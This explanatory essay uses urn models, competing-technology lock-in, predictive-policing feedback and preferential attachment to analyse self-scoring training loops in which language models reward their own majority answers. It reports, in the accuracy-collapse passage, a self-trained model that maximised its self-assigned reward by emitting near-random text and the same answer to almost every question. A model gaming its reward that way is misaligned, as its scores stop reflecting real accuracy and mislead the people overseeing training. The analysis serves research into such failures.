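# Rich-get-richer dynamics when an AI model scores and trains on its own outputs

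## How a model that scores itself resembles an urn

In a self-scoring loop, an AI model repeatedly generates outputs, scores them itself, and trains towards the ones that scored highly. The loop needs no answer key, which is useful because human labels cost money and don't exist for hard enough questions. But an answer that the model already gives often gets more chances to earn a high score, and training then makes it more frequent still, so the loop may entrench whichever answer was ahead at the start. Probability theorists have studied this kind of feedback for a century, mostly using urns full of coloured balls. This section starts with the simplest urn, partly because its effect is weaker than its reputation suggests.

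### One turn of the loop

A language model writes text by sampling, so 100 attempts at the same question may produce a dozen different answers, some far more often than others. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. Suppose the correct answer to an arithmetic problem is 15, but the policy gives 12 with probability 0.5, 15 with probability 0.3, and other numbers with the remaining probability of 0.2.

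In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a loop that many later groups have modified. The model first writes 64 answers to the question. On average, 32 of them will be "12" and about 19 will be "15". The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if not. To raise the reward, a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that rewarded answers become slightly more probable. (Zuo and colleagues use 32 of the 64 answers for this step.) The probability of "12" might go from 0.50 to 0.51, and the next round samples from the updated model.

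In this example the loop has trained the model towards a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split such errors into two parts. The first is bias, which means that the model's most probable answer is wrong. The second is chance variation from a finite sample, which helps here because the correct answer, 15, will beat 12 in about 3 votes out of 100. More sampling removes the chance variation but not the bias, which Wang and colleagues point out is generally impossible to detect without an outside source of answers.

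The loop can still be useful. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, without using any labels. Other loops replace the vote with the model's confidence in its own text, or with its written verdict on its own work. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), though, most methods descended from *TTRL* still rely on how often the model generates an answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of the vote as "rich-get-richer", a phrase also used for urns.

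### Pólya's urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeat this forever. George Pólya used this scheme in the 1920s to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) treats it as the basic case from which most of the later theory grew.

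Red's share is the fraction of the balls that are red. It looks as though the leader's share ought to grow, since the leader is the likelier colour to gain a ball. On average it does not. Let the urn hold N balls, with red's share equal to x, so that there are xN red balls. With probability x the next draw is red and the share becomes (xN + 1)/(N + 1). With probability 1 − x the draw is black and the share becomes xN/(N + 1). The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is

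(xN + x)/(N + 1) = x.

The leading color gains a ball more often, but each ball adds less to a share that is already large. The two effects cancel exactly, so the color's expected share after the next draw equals its current share. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The average share of red balls across runs stays constant, but each run drifts for a while and then settles at a different share. A neat proof in Pemantle's survey starts from the fact that the order of the draws does not affect their probability. From one red and one black ball, the sequence red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The sequence black, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. De Finetti's theorem then implies that the draws behave like flips of a biased coin whose bias was picked at random once, before the first flip, and that the share of red balls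 converges to that bias.

The spread of the final shares depends on how many balls the urn held at the start. If the urn starts with a red balls and b black balls, the final share of red follows the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a + b), the starting share, as the martingale property requires. Its variance is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)).

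With a = b = 1, the density is flat, so red's final share is equally likely to be near 3%, 50% or 97%. With a = b = 100, the mean is still one half, but the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to about 0.035, and roughly 19 runs in 20 finish between 43% and 57%. Both urns start at exactly 50:50 and differ only in their initial mass. The initial share alone is therefore not enough to predict the course of growth, a point Franchini (2025) makes about a wider class of urns in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*.

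The same arithmetic explains why early draws matter so much. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, the first draw moves red's share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth draw moves it by less than one percentage point. In an urn that starts with N balls, the first n draws fix a fraction n/(N + n) of the eventual variance between runs. Starting with one ball of each color, two draws fix half of the variance and 18 draws fix 90%. Starting with 100 of each, it takes 200 draws to fix half.

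So early luck persists in each colour's share of Pólya's urn, but the urn does not tend towards a single colour. Starting from one ball of each colour, the chance that either finishes above 99% is only 2%, and a colour whose share settles near 40% stays there while still gaining balls. One colour does tend to dominate when the additions are large compared with the starting stock. If the urn starts with a and b balls of the two colours and each draw adds c balls instead of one, the limiting share follows a Beta(a/c, b/c) distribution, a result of Eggenberger and Pólya that *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* restates. Large additions therefore act like a small starting stock. With one ball of each colour at the start and 100 added per draw, about 95% of runs finish with one colour above 99%, because the first draw nearly decides the outcome.

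### Translating the urn into a model

Learning was modelled as an urn before language models existed. Psychologists proposed long ago that animals and people choose an action in proportion to the reward it has earned them so far. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* notes that if every action earns the same reward, this rule is mathematically Pólya's urn, with one colour per action. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses urns in the same way to model a sender and a receiver who learn a shared code. The match is exact in those models because the accumulated reward is a running total, but for a language model it is closer in some respects than in others.

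| Urn | Self-scoring loop | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | One final answer to one question | Approximate, since answers overlap |
| Share of a colour | Probability of that answer under the policy | Exact |
| Drawing a ball | Sampling an answer | Exact if the sampler leaves the probabilities alone |
| Adding balls | Updating the weights | Analogy |
| Balls at the start | What pretraining, the long first stage of training on existing text, left in the model | Analogy |

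Franchini gives a usable test for an exact match, at least for two-colour urns whose next addition depends only on the current share. The process must contain a count that rises by zero or one at each step, with a probability that depends on the past only through the current share. A language model contains no such count. Each update changes the model's weights by an amount that depends on the learning rate (the step size engineers choose), the training algorithm and the text of the sampled answer.

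The urn's constant expected share has an approximate counterpart in a model that trains on exact samples of its own output without scoring them. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) shows that the expected update in this case is zero, ignoring effects that grow with the square of the step size. In a single run with Qwen3-1.7B, using one training pass per round over exact samples, the entropy of the model's answers (a measure of how spread out its choices are) barely changed over four rounds (0.296 against 0.292). The paper's standard recipe, which trained on each answer twice and excluded improbable words from sampling, reduced entropy from 0.293 to 0.117, so ordinary engineering choices can make a model's answers less varied when it trains on its own output.

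The urn's shrinking steps carry over less well to a model. In Pólya's urn, later draws change the proportions less because the total number of balls keeps growing. Nothing in a model's weights grows in that way, and with a constant learning rate the ten-thousandth sample can move the policy as far as the tenth did. Pemantle's survey separates psychological models with a constant step from urn models because their long-run behaviour differs. Under the Beta(a/c, b/c) rule, the equivalent of the urn's starting balls is the strength of the pretrained preference relative to the size of the updates, and nobody can read either quantity directly off a model.

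A model's answers are also less distinct than the colours in an urn. The answers 0.5 and 1/2 are the same, and two different answers may share most of their reasoning, so an update that favours one can make the other more likely. One update also shifts the answers to many questions, because they all depend on the same weights. Finally, a plain urn reinforces every draw, whereas a majority vote reinforces only the leading answer. This makes the training loop a nonlinear urn, in which an answer's chance of being reinforced no longer equals its share of the model's outputs.

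*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares Pólya's urn with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm that scores each sampled answer relative to the others for the same question. It concludes that the two have "identical rich-get-richer dynamics", but the paper's own toy experiment shows that this is too strong. Lochab, Li and Zhang gave a tiny policy 20 possible outputs, marked three as correct, started those three at equal probability and trained for 300 steps. The reward was true correctness, so this was not a self-scoring loop. In all five runs one correct output came to dominate: the first in three runs, the second in one and the third in one. An urn would also make the winner arbitrary, but Pólya's urn with small additions would not gradually produce a single winner every time. The difference must come from stronger feedback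 than Pólya's or from a step size that doesn't shrink.

### Lock-in, diversity loss and accuracy collapse

Pemantle reports that economists use "lock-in" for the random limit of an urn, which would include a run that settles at 60:40. Here the word has a narrower meaning, that one option holds so large a share that the loop will not in practice displace it, whether or not it is the best. In the earlier arithmetic problem, if the wrong answer 12 reaches a probability of 0.999 and the correct answer 15 falls to 0.0005, a batch of 64 samples contains a 15 only about 3% of the time. Any 15 that does appear loses the vote and gets no reward. He et al. observed movement toward this state when they trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with its own confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model more likely to give the answer it had favoured at the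 outset, right or wrong.

Diversity loss is a fall in the number or evenness of a model's outputs. In the toy runs of Lochab and colleagues, for example, the policy went from three correct outputs to essentially one while its total probability of being correct stayed high. Number and evenness need separate measurements. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own text for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the original model, yet its most common word was less dominant. Diversity had therefore fallen when measured by counting distinct words, but risen under a measure that gives most weight to common words.

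Accuracy collapse is a sustained fall in correct answers during training, usually while the model's own score keeps rising. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran a majority-vote loop on about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy on separate test problems rose for about 400 to 600 training steps, then fell just as the self-assigned reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which maximized agreement among its answers and therefore its reward.

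The same team also ran the loop on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The model again converged on a single answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. Lock-in can therefore occur without collapse, and Pólya's urn alone does not imply even lock-in. An explanation still has to identify which conditions make an early lead permanent, and what determines whether the model then loses only variety or accuracy too.

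## How strongly an early lead feeds back on itself

In Pólya's urn, a colour's chance of gaining the next ball equals its share. This equality fails in a loop that favours common answers more than in proportion to their share. An early lead tends to grow if the leader's chance exceeds its share and to fade if its chance is lower. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, replaced Pólya's rule with an arbitrary urn function f, so that when red's share is x, the next ball is red with probability f(x).

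### Drift and fixed points

Suppose the urn holds n balls. Repeating the averaging done for Pólya's urn, but with f(x) as the chance of drawing red, gives an expected change in red's share of

(f(x) − x)/(n + 1).

The numerator, the urn function minus the share, is the drift. Pólya's urn has f(x) = x, so its drift is zero at every share. On a plot of f(x) against x for any other rule, red's share tends to rise where the graph lies above the diagonal f(x) = x and to fall where it lies below. The shares at which the graph meets the diagonal are the fixed points. Hill and colleagues proved that if f is continuous, the share converges to one of these points with probability 1.

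Some fixed points are unreachable in practice. A fixed point attracts if the graph of f crosses the diagonal from above to below, as it does when the slope there is below 1. The drift is then positive just to the left of the crossing and negative just to the right, so a share that strays tends to return. If the graph crosses from below to above, as it does when the slope is above 1, the signs are reversed and the point repels, because any chance displacement tends to grow. Hill and colleagues showed, for urn functions that stay strictly between 0 and 1, that every fixed point with slope below 1 has a positive chance of being the final share, and that those with slope above 1 have no chance.

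A flat function such as f(x) = 0.3 makes the draws independent flips of a biased coin, and the share ends at 30% wherever it began. A sloping line, f(x) = a + bx with b between 0 and 1, contains feedback, because a leading colour gets more draws than a trailing one. But the share still moves towards the line's only fixed point, a/(1 − b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, a colour that holds 90% of the balls gains only 82% of the next draws, so its share falls back towards 50%.

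The lead can fade very slowly. Franchini derives a trajectory equation for large urns in which the distance from the fixed point shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − b)). Here that is n^(−0.2), so halving the lead takes 32 times as many balls. Anyone who stopped watching when the urn had doubled in size could easily mistake this fading lead for a permanent one.

An S-shaped function can cross the diagonal three times. The middle crossing then repels, the outer two attract, and the starting share and early luck determine which side wins. The winner need not take everything, though. In a market model that Franchini reviews, each customer asks three earlier buyers, chosen at random, and follows their majority with probability p. Below p = 5/6 the two products end with equal shares. At p = 0.9 one product settles at about 85% of the market and its rival keeps the other 15% indefinitely. (A majority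 vote over a model's own samples also produces an S-shaped urn function.)

### Power feedback

The usual way to vary the strength of feedback is to choose an option that has k balls with probability proportional to k^g, where g is called the feedback exponent. At g = 0 the counts have no effect, and at g = 1 the process is Pólya's urn. Sampling from a language model at a temperature below 1 involves a similar exponent, since it raises the model's word probabilities to a power above 1 before rescaling them.

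With two options, the total number of balls cancels and leaves the urn function

f(x) = x^g / (x^g + (1 − x)^g).

The leader's odds of gaining the next ball are its current odds raised to the power g. With a 2-to-1 lead, its chance is 2/3 at g = 1, 4/5 at g = 2, and about 59% at g = 1/2. The slope of f at an even split is g, so shares near an even split tend to move back toward it when g is below 1 and away from it when g is above 1.

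Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher proved in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* that when g is below 1, even a lopsided urn returns towards equality, while above 1 the leader's advantage grows by some factor each time the number of balls doubles. Near an even split, the trajectory equation makes that advantage grow as n^(g − 1), where n is the number of balls. At g = 2, the advantage doubles each time the number of balls doubles. At g = 1.1, it grows by only 7% each time, so the number of balls must grow about a thousandfold before the advantage doubles.

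Exact calculations by Drinea and colleagues also show one colour taking over much faster at g = 2 than at g = 1.1. Starting from one ball of each colour at g = 1.1, the chance that either colour holds more than 80% of the balls is still below 80% when the urn contains a million. At g = 2, the trailing colour has five or fewer balls in 86% of runs when the urn contains only a thousand. Much of that speed comes from starting with so few balls. A product formula in the paper implies that, with the same start at g = 2, the colour that wins the first draw also wins every later draw in about 54% of runs. When the urn started with 1,000 balls of each colour instead, the g = 2 distribution at a million balls looked more like the one for g = 1.1.

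### The monopoly theorem

An option has a monopoly if it receives every draw after some point. This is stronger than having a share that tends to 100%, because a rival could still keep gaining balls at an ever lower rate. Let an option with k balls have weight f(k), where f now takes a count rather than a share. By the monopoly theorem, some option achieves monopoly with probability 1 if the sum of 1/f(k) over all k converges, and with probability 0 if it diverges.

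The proof uses an idea from the statistician Herman Rubin, which Oliveira explains in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*. Each option has its own random alarm clock, which runs independently of the others. While an option has k balls, the wait until its next alarm follows an exponential distribution with rate f(k), so the average wait is 1/f(k). Each alarm adds one ball to that option, which changes the rate for its next wait.

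The alarms reproduce the urn because of two properties of exponential waits. If option A has a balls and option B has b, then A's alarm comes first with probability f(a)/(f(a) + f(b)), which is the urn's rule. Exponential waits are also memoryless, so when A's alarm goes off, B's remaining wait has the same distribution as a fresh one. Every later alarm therefore follows the urn's rule too.

A's waits, from its starting count onwards, add up to a total T_A, whose average is the sum of 1/f(k). If that sum converges, T_A is finite with probability 1, so A collects infinitely many balls in a finite time. The same holds for B and its total T_B. Because the two totals are independent and have continuous distributions, the probability that they are equal is zero. If T_A is smaller, then by time T_A option A has received infinitely many balls and B only finitely many. All of the urn's draws happen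 before T_A, so after some draw A receives every ball and has a monopoly.

For the converse, suppose the sum of 1/f(k) diverges. Then the average of e^(−T_A), which is the product of 1/(1 + 1/f(k)) over all k, is zero. Since e^(−T_A) is never negative, it must be zero, so T_A is infinite, as is T_B. Both clocks therefore keep producing alarms forever, and both options keep gaining balls. With more than two options, the same argument applies to each pair.

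For power feedback, the sum of the reciprocal weights is 1 + 1/2^g + 1/3^g + …, which converges exactly when g is above 1. Near this boundary, the weight k log k does not produce a monopoly but k(log k)² does, although the two are hard to tell apart at any realistic count. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) extends the result to random weights, for which the probability of monopoly is still either zero or one.

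Below the threshold, one option can lead permanently without gaining a monopoly. According to *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, one of two options eventually takes the lead for good when g is above 1/2 but no greater than 1. If g is below 1, the shares still converge to 50:50, because the leader's margin grows more slowly than the total number of balls. At g = 1/2 or less, neither option keeps the lead forever.

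The theorem is exact for urns but applies to language models only by analogy. A model keeps no growing count of past answers. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) also points out that Rubin's construction works only if each step adds exactly one ball, whereas a training update normally uses a whole batch of answers. The drift argument applies better because it needs only the current share. If a policy moved by 1% of the drift at each update, then with g = 1.1 a small advantage would double in about 700 updates. An urn would have to grow a thousandfold for the advantage to double. Weak feedback that has little effect in an urn could therefore have a substantial effect in training.

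### How large a lead decides the winner

Above the threshold some option must win, but the monopoly theorem gives no odds for the current leader. Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer (2004), in *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes*, found a simple approximation. Let the two options start with 2a balls in total, and write the leader's count as

a + λ√(a/(4g − 2)).

When a is large, the leader's probability of eventual monopoly is close to Φ(λ), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below λ. The approximation is already accurate at 200 balls, where Mitzenmacher and colleagues compared it with near-exact calculations:

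| Starting counts | Leader wins, g = 1.5 | Leader wins, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 and 99 | 57.9% | 59.6% |
| 105 and 95 | 84.2% | 89.0% |
| 110 and 90 | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The square root follows from how the alarm clocks' waits add up. Each extra ball at the start removes one wait of about 1/f(a) from the leader's total. The random variation in the totals comes mainly from later waits, whose number is comparable to a. Because these waits are independent, their combined variation grows only as the square root of their number. A lead therefore becomes decisive when it is a few times √a.

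The decisive lead, measured as a share, therefore shrinks as the urn grows. At g = 2 with 200 balls, a leader needs about 54% of them to have a 97.7% chance of winning. With two million balls, 50.04% is enough for the same chance, so the contest may be nearly settled while the shares still look equal.

*Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* shows that the favourite's chance of leading at every moment depends on the same square-root scale and is approximately 2Φ(λ) − 1. For the 105–95 start at g = 2, this gives 78%, compared with an 89% chance of eventually winning. In about one run in nine, then, the favourite loses its lead at some point but still wins.

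Larger leads are much safer. Oliveira proved that if at least 52% of the balls in a large urn belong to one option, that option's share will almost certainly never drop to 51%. Reaching such a lead from a small start is the slow part. Oliveira found that the chance of still having no clear leader after n balls falls only in proportion to n^(1 − g). Multiplying the number of balls by ten cuts this chance by 90% at g = 2, but by only about 20% at g = 1.1.

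The losing option may also gain many balls before it stops. Drinea and colleagues approximated its growth by the differential equation dy/dx = y^g/x^g, where x is the losing option's count and y is the winner's. At g = 2, 1/x − 1/y stays constant. If x starts at 100 and y at 200, the constant is 1/200, so x approaches 200 as y grows without limit. The exact average for x when the urn reached a million balls was 201. At g = 1.5, the same equation and starting counts give the loser a final count of about 1,165. In both cases, the loser's share of the balls falls towards zero.

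A language model's answer probabilities alone are not enough to compute these odds, because the equivalent of the urn's starting number of balls is unknown. Probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475 match an urn with 105 and 95 balls, but they also match one with 21 and 19, where the lead is much less secure.

### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur made this kind of feedback famous by using it to explain how technologies come to be adopted in markets. It requires increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. *Path dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A railway benefits more from a gauge when more of its connecting lines use it.

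The main model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) is a random walk rather than an urn. Two types of buyer arrive in random order and in equal numbers. One type prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but both value each technology more as its adoption rises. While adoption is nearly level, all buyers follow their own taste, so A's lead over B moves up or down by one with equal probability. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even buyers who would have preferred the other choose it, and it stays ahead. If a lead of 10 adopters is enough to convert the other type, either technology is equally likely to win, and it takes 100 adoptions on average for one to reach that lead.

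*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gave the argument its best-known form. Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better technology, that no one can predict the winner from buyers' tastes and the technologies' returns, and that a small subsidy cannot reverse the result afterwards. With diminishing returns, the same random arrivals always lead to an even split. Arthur also worked with Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski on urn versions, in which the shape of the urn function plays the role of increasing returns.

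The 1983 paper's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, Britain's narrow railway gauge and the petrol car's victory over steam. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that lock-in to an inferior option is rarely demonstrated. A model can show that such lock-in is possible, but a claim that it happened also needs evidence that the losing option would have been better. A sceptical account on FindLaw sets a demanding standard, under which a superior alternative must exist, people must know about it, and switching to it must not be expensive. Arthur's cases do not clearly meet this standard. The keyboard example relies on a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster, and the steam example relies on later estimates of what a fully developed steam car could have achieved.

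In Arthur's framework, the absence of a superior rival is weak evidence that the winner was best. If technologies improve through use, the loser never gets the development that would have revealed its potential. Switching costs are also part of the mechanism, because users and equipment adapt to the early choice. A definition that requires these costs to be low therefore excludes many of the cases Arthur had in mind. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it cannot show that an inferior technology won in any particular market.

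The dispute is easier to settle for a model that answers mathematics questions, because researchers can compare the locked-in answer with an answer key they kept out of training.

Power feedback also seems too strong for many markets. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) observes that real monopolies are usually weaker than the model's, often with more than one very large competitor. Arthur had already noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption run out. Franchini also describes experiments on social influence in which a less appealing option lost a lead that the experimenters had given it. Popularity influenced people, but too weakly to preserve the lead. Lock-in depends on the whole shape of the urn function, so evidence that popularity helps is not enough to predict it.

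### Recovering the urn function from a trajectory

Franchini shows how to work backwards from an observed run to the urn function that produced it. Since the share changes by about (f(x) − x)/n per ball in a large urn, rearranging gives

f(x) = x + n × (change in x per added ball).

Suppose an urn grows from 1,000 to 1,100 balls while red's share rises from 60% to 61%. The number of red balls rises from 600 to 671, so 71 of the 100 added balls are red, and f is about 0.71 at a share of 60.5%. If the rule is power feedback, the exponent is the logarithm of the odds 0.71/0.29 divided by the logarithm of the odds 0.605/0.395, or about 2.1.

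The method recovers f only at shares the run visited. If an urn stays at 60% throughout, we learn that 60% is a fixed point but not whether a smaller lead would also have lasted. Real data are also noisy, and Franchini notes that they need a further statistical step. In the example, chance alone could easily move the 71 draws up or down by nine, which makes any exponent from about 1.1 to 3.3 plausible. Averaging many runs from the same start would narrow that range.

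For a language model, the equivalent data would be an answer's probability at successive points in training. The urn formula does not carry over directly, because a model has no equivalent of n and the observed change combines the drift with an unknown step size. The sign of the average change would still show whether the answer tends to gain or lose at each probability, and therefore which values its probability tends to move toward. This assumes that the next change depends only on the answer's current probability, which is no longer true once the model also trains on other questions.

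## Unequal quality, newcomers and outside supply

In the urn models so far, all colours followed the same rules and were present from the start, and the balls added depended only on what was already in the urn. Real competitors differ in quality and arrive at different times, and some of the supply usually comes from outside the loop. Each of these differences affects which competitor wins and how much an early lead helps.

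### When one option is better

In a randomly reinforced urn, each draw adds a random number of balls of the drawn colour, and draws of one colour add more on average than draws of the other. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) applies this urn to clinical trials. The colour drawn determines the next patient's treatment, and a good result adds balls of that colour, so the better treatment should reach more and more patients.

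With linear feedback, the better colour eventually takes the whole share, however far behind it starts. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) states the theorem for two colours. The better colour must start with at least one ball, never lose balls when drawn, and tend to add more balls than its rival, meaning that for any number k it is at least as likely to add k or more.

The alarm clocks from the proof of the monopoly theorem also show how fast this happens. This time each ball has its own clock, which rings at random, on average once per unit of time. Every clock is equally likely to ring next, so the sequence of rings reproduces the urn's draws. A colour with k balls and a mean addition of m gains about mk balls per unit of time, so its count grows exponentially with time t, as e^(mt).

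Let the stronger colour have mean m and the weaker 0.9m. Their counts grow as W₁e^(mt) and W₂e^(0.9mt), where W₁ and W₂ are positive random numbers that depend on early luck. Nearly all the balls eventually belong to the stronger colour, so the number of draws n also grows like e^(mt). The weaker colour's share therefore falls as e^(−0.1mt), or n^(−0.1). Over a millionfold increase in n, that is only a factor of four. (If the two means are equal, the exponentials cancel and only the luck remains, which is Pólya's urn again.)

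The factor of four applies once the weaker share is already small. The same growth law gives these figures for a large urn that starts at 50:50:

| Weaker option's mean, relative to the stronger | Its share after thousandfold growth | Its share after millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 48% | 47% |

If the weaker option has a head start, the better one takes much longer to catch up. When the weaker option begins with ten times as many balls and is 0.9 times as good, the better one catches up only after the urn has grown nearly two-billion-fold. With the same head start but a weaker option that is half as good, 18-fold growth is enough. So when the difference in quality is small, the early leader is locked in for practical purposes, even though the theorem guarantees that it eventually loses.

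A feedback exponent above 1 doesn't guarantee that the better option wins either. Suppose an option's weight is its quality times its count raised to the power g, a rule that Franchini finds behind several models of recommendation and data collection. The drift is then zero at one interior share and pushes the better option's share away from that point on either side. In a large urn, the better option wins if it starts above that share and loses if it starts below. If the worse option has 0.9 times the quality of the better one, the threshold is 47% when g = 2 and 26% when g = 1.1. The better option can overcome a moderate early deficit when feedback is weak, but only a very small one when feedback is strong.

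The n^(−0.1) rate applies to language models only by analogy, because it depends on the urn's steps shrinking as draws accumulate. In clock time, the weaker share falls exponentially. When a model trains with a constant step size, its training steps correspond more closely to clock time than to the number of draws, so the urn probably overstates how long a slightly worse answer would survive in training.

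### Predictive policing

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used this urn to explain a fault in software that tells police where to patrol. The software sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes, and the patrols record the crimes they find there. In the model, each ball is a recorded incident, and its colour represents one of two areas. The colour of the ball drawn decides which area the police visit, and if they discover an incident there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

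Suppose a visit turns up an incident 11% of the time in the first area and 10% of the time in the second. The mean additions to the urn are then 0.11 and 0.10 per visit, so the first area ends up with all the patrols. That area does have more crime, but patrols in proportion to crime would be split 52:48.

The ratio of the means is 10/11, so this also takes a long time. If both areas started with the same large number of records, the second would still receive 34% of the patrols after the total had grown a thousandfold. If they started with only a few records, early luck could put the second area ahead for most of that time.

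The correction is to discount each discovery by how often the police visit the place. Let x be the first area's share of the records, and so its chance of a visit. When the police discover an incident there, the software adds it to the urn only with probability 1 − x. An incident in the second area goes in with probability x. The chances of adding a ball are now

first area: x × 0.11 × (1 − x)

second area: (1 − x) × 0.10 × x.

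The factor x(1 − x) in both lines cancels, so the next ball belongs to the first area with probability 0.11/0.21, or 52%, whatever the current share. The urn function is therefore flat, so the early draws no longer matter.

If one area already has 99% of the records, the correction throws away 99% of what the police discover there. It also requires the probability of each visit, which is easy to work out in an urn model and harder in a real police force. But it changes only the software's input data, so it can be applied to a program whose internals are secret.

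The information needed to correct the loop remains available even when one colour dominates. *Asymptotic properties of a multicolored random reinforced urn model* (2024), which connects these urns to the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, derives estimates that converge to the true mean addition for every colour, including the losing ones. Losing colours keep being drawn, though more and more rarely, so anyone who recorded the visits as well as the discoveries could still work out that the areas differ by one percentage point.

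### Newcomers

So far the set of colours has been fixed. Models that let new colours enter go back to Yule in 1925 and Herbert Simon in 1955, according to *Dynamical fitness models* (2019). Simon wanted to explain why a few words are so much more common than the rest. In his model, the next word of a text is new with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats a word picked at random from the text so far. Derek de Solla Price later applied the idea to scientific papers, which attract citations roughly in proportion to those they already have.

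Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed the best-known rich-get-richer model in 1999, for networks such as the web. Nodes arrive one at a time, and each links to m existing nodes. Under the model's rule, called preferential attachment, the probability that a link goes to a given node is that node's number of links divided by the total for all nodes (*Evolving Networks Created by Preferential Attachment and Decay*, 2026).

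After t arrivals the links add up to about 2mt, because each link has two ends. A node with k links therefore gains about m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) per arrival. If it arrived at time s with m links, it now has

k = m√(t/s).

In a network of a million nodes, the 100th node to arrive has about 100 times as many links as the newest. But it has only 0.005% of all link ends, and this share, which is 1/(2√(st)) for the s-th node to arrive in a network of t nodes, keeps falling as the network grows. Under linear feedback, then, a steady stream of newcomers prevents any one node from permanently dominating the network, although the oldest nodes still have the most links.

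If a node's chance of gaining a link is proportional to k^g, where k is the number of links it already has, the outcome depends on g. When g is below 1 (the sublinear case), an early node's links grow only as a power of log t, and no very large hubs appear. When g is 1, the square-root law holds, and the number of nodes with k links falls roughly as 1/k³. When g is above 1 (the superlinear case), one node ends up with nearly all the links.

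Newcomers make a strict monopoly harder to reach. After t arrivals, the hub's weight is about t^g and the other nodes' combined weight is about t, so the next link goes to a node other than the hub with probability about t^(1 − g). The sum of these probabilities over all arrivals is finite only if g is above 2. When g is between 1 and 2, the other nodes keep gaining links forever, but at a rate that falls toward zero. With a fixed set of options, by contrast, any g above 1 produces a monopoly.

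In the basic model, older nodes tend to have more links. The review *The structure and function of complex networks* cites work by Adamic and Huberman showing that the real web lacks this correlation. Ginestra Bianconi and Barabási therefore gave each node a fitness η, and made its chance of gaining a link proportional to η × k, where k is the number of links it already has. The links of a node that joined at time s then grow with time t as (t/s)^(η/C), where C is the same for every node, so a fitter node that joins later can overtake older ones.

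How long a fitter newcomer takes to catch up with an older node depends heavily on how much fitter it is. If the 1,000th node has twice the fitness of the 10th, it catches up when the network reaches 100,000 nodes. If the 10th node is 0.9 times as fit as the 1,000th, the newcomer doesn't catch up until the network reaches 10²¹ nodes.

Bianconi and Barabási also predicted, from simulations, that a single node could capture a fixed fraction of all links, and the review repeats this as a "winner takes all" effect. This prediction turned out to be wrong for their model. *Robust analysis of preferential attachment models with fitness* (2013) distinguishes a "fit-get-richer" phase from a condensation phase, in which a positive fraction of the links gathers at the maximum fitness. *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes* (2016) shows that these links are spread over a succession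 of nodes rather than held by one. Each node is closer to the maximum fitness than the last, and every leader eventually loses ground to a slightly fitter newcomer. The paper therefore calls the name "winner-takes-all" heavily misleading.

Under a different rule, one node can hold a positive fraction of the network. In *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitness* (Freeman and Jordan, 2018), each new node draws several candidates with probability proportional to their number of links, then attaches to the fittest. This resembles the common practice of sampling several answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score.

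It is less clear how well fitness describes real networks. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) criticizes the fitness models for having too many adjustable parameters and for assuming linear attachment, although researchers tested them on citation networks, where attachment is nonlinear. If the true attachment exponent is a little above 1, a model that assumes 1 may attribute a node's growth to fitness when it came only from having a lead.

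### An archive of agents that modify themselves

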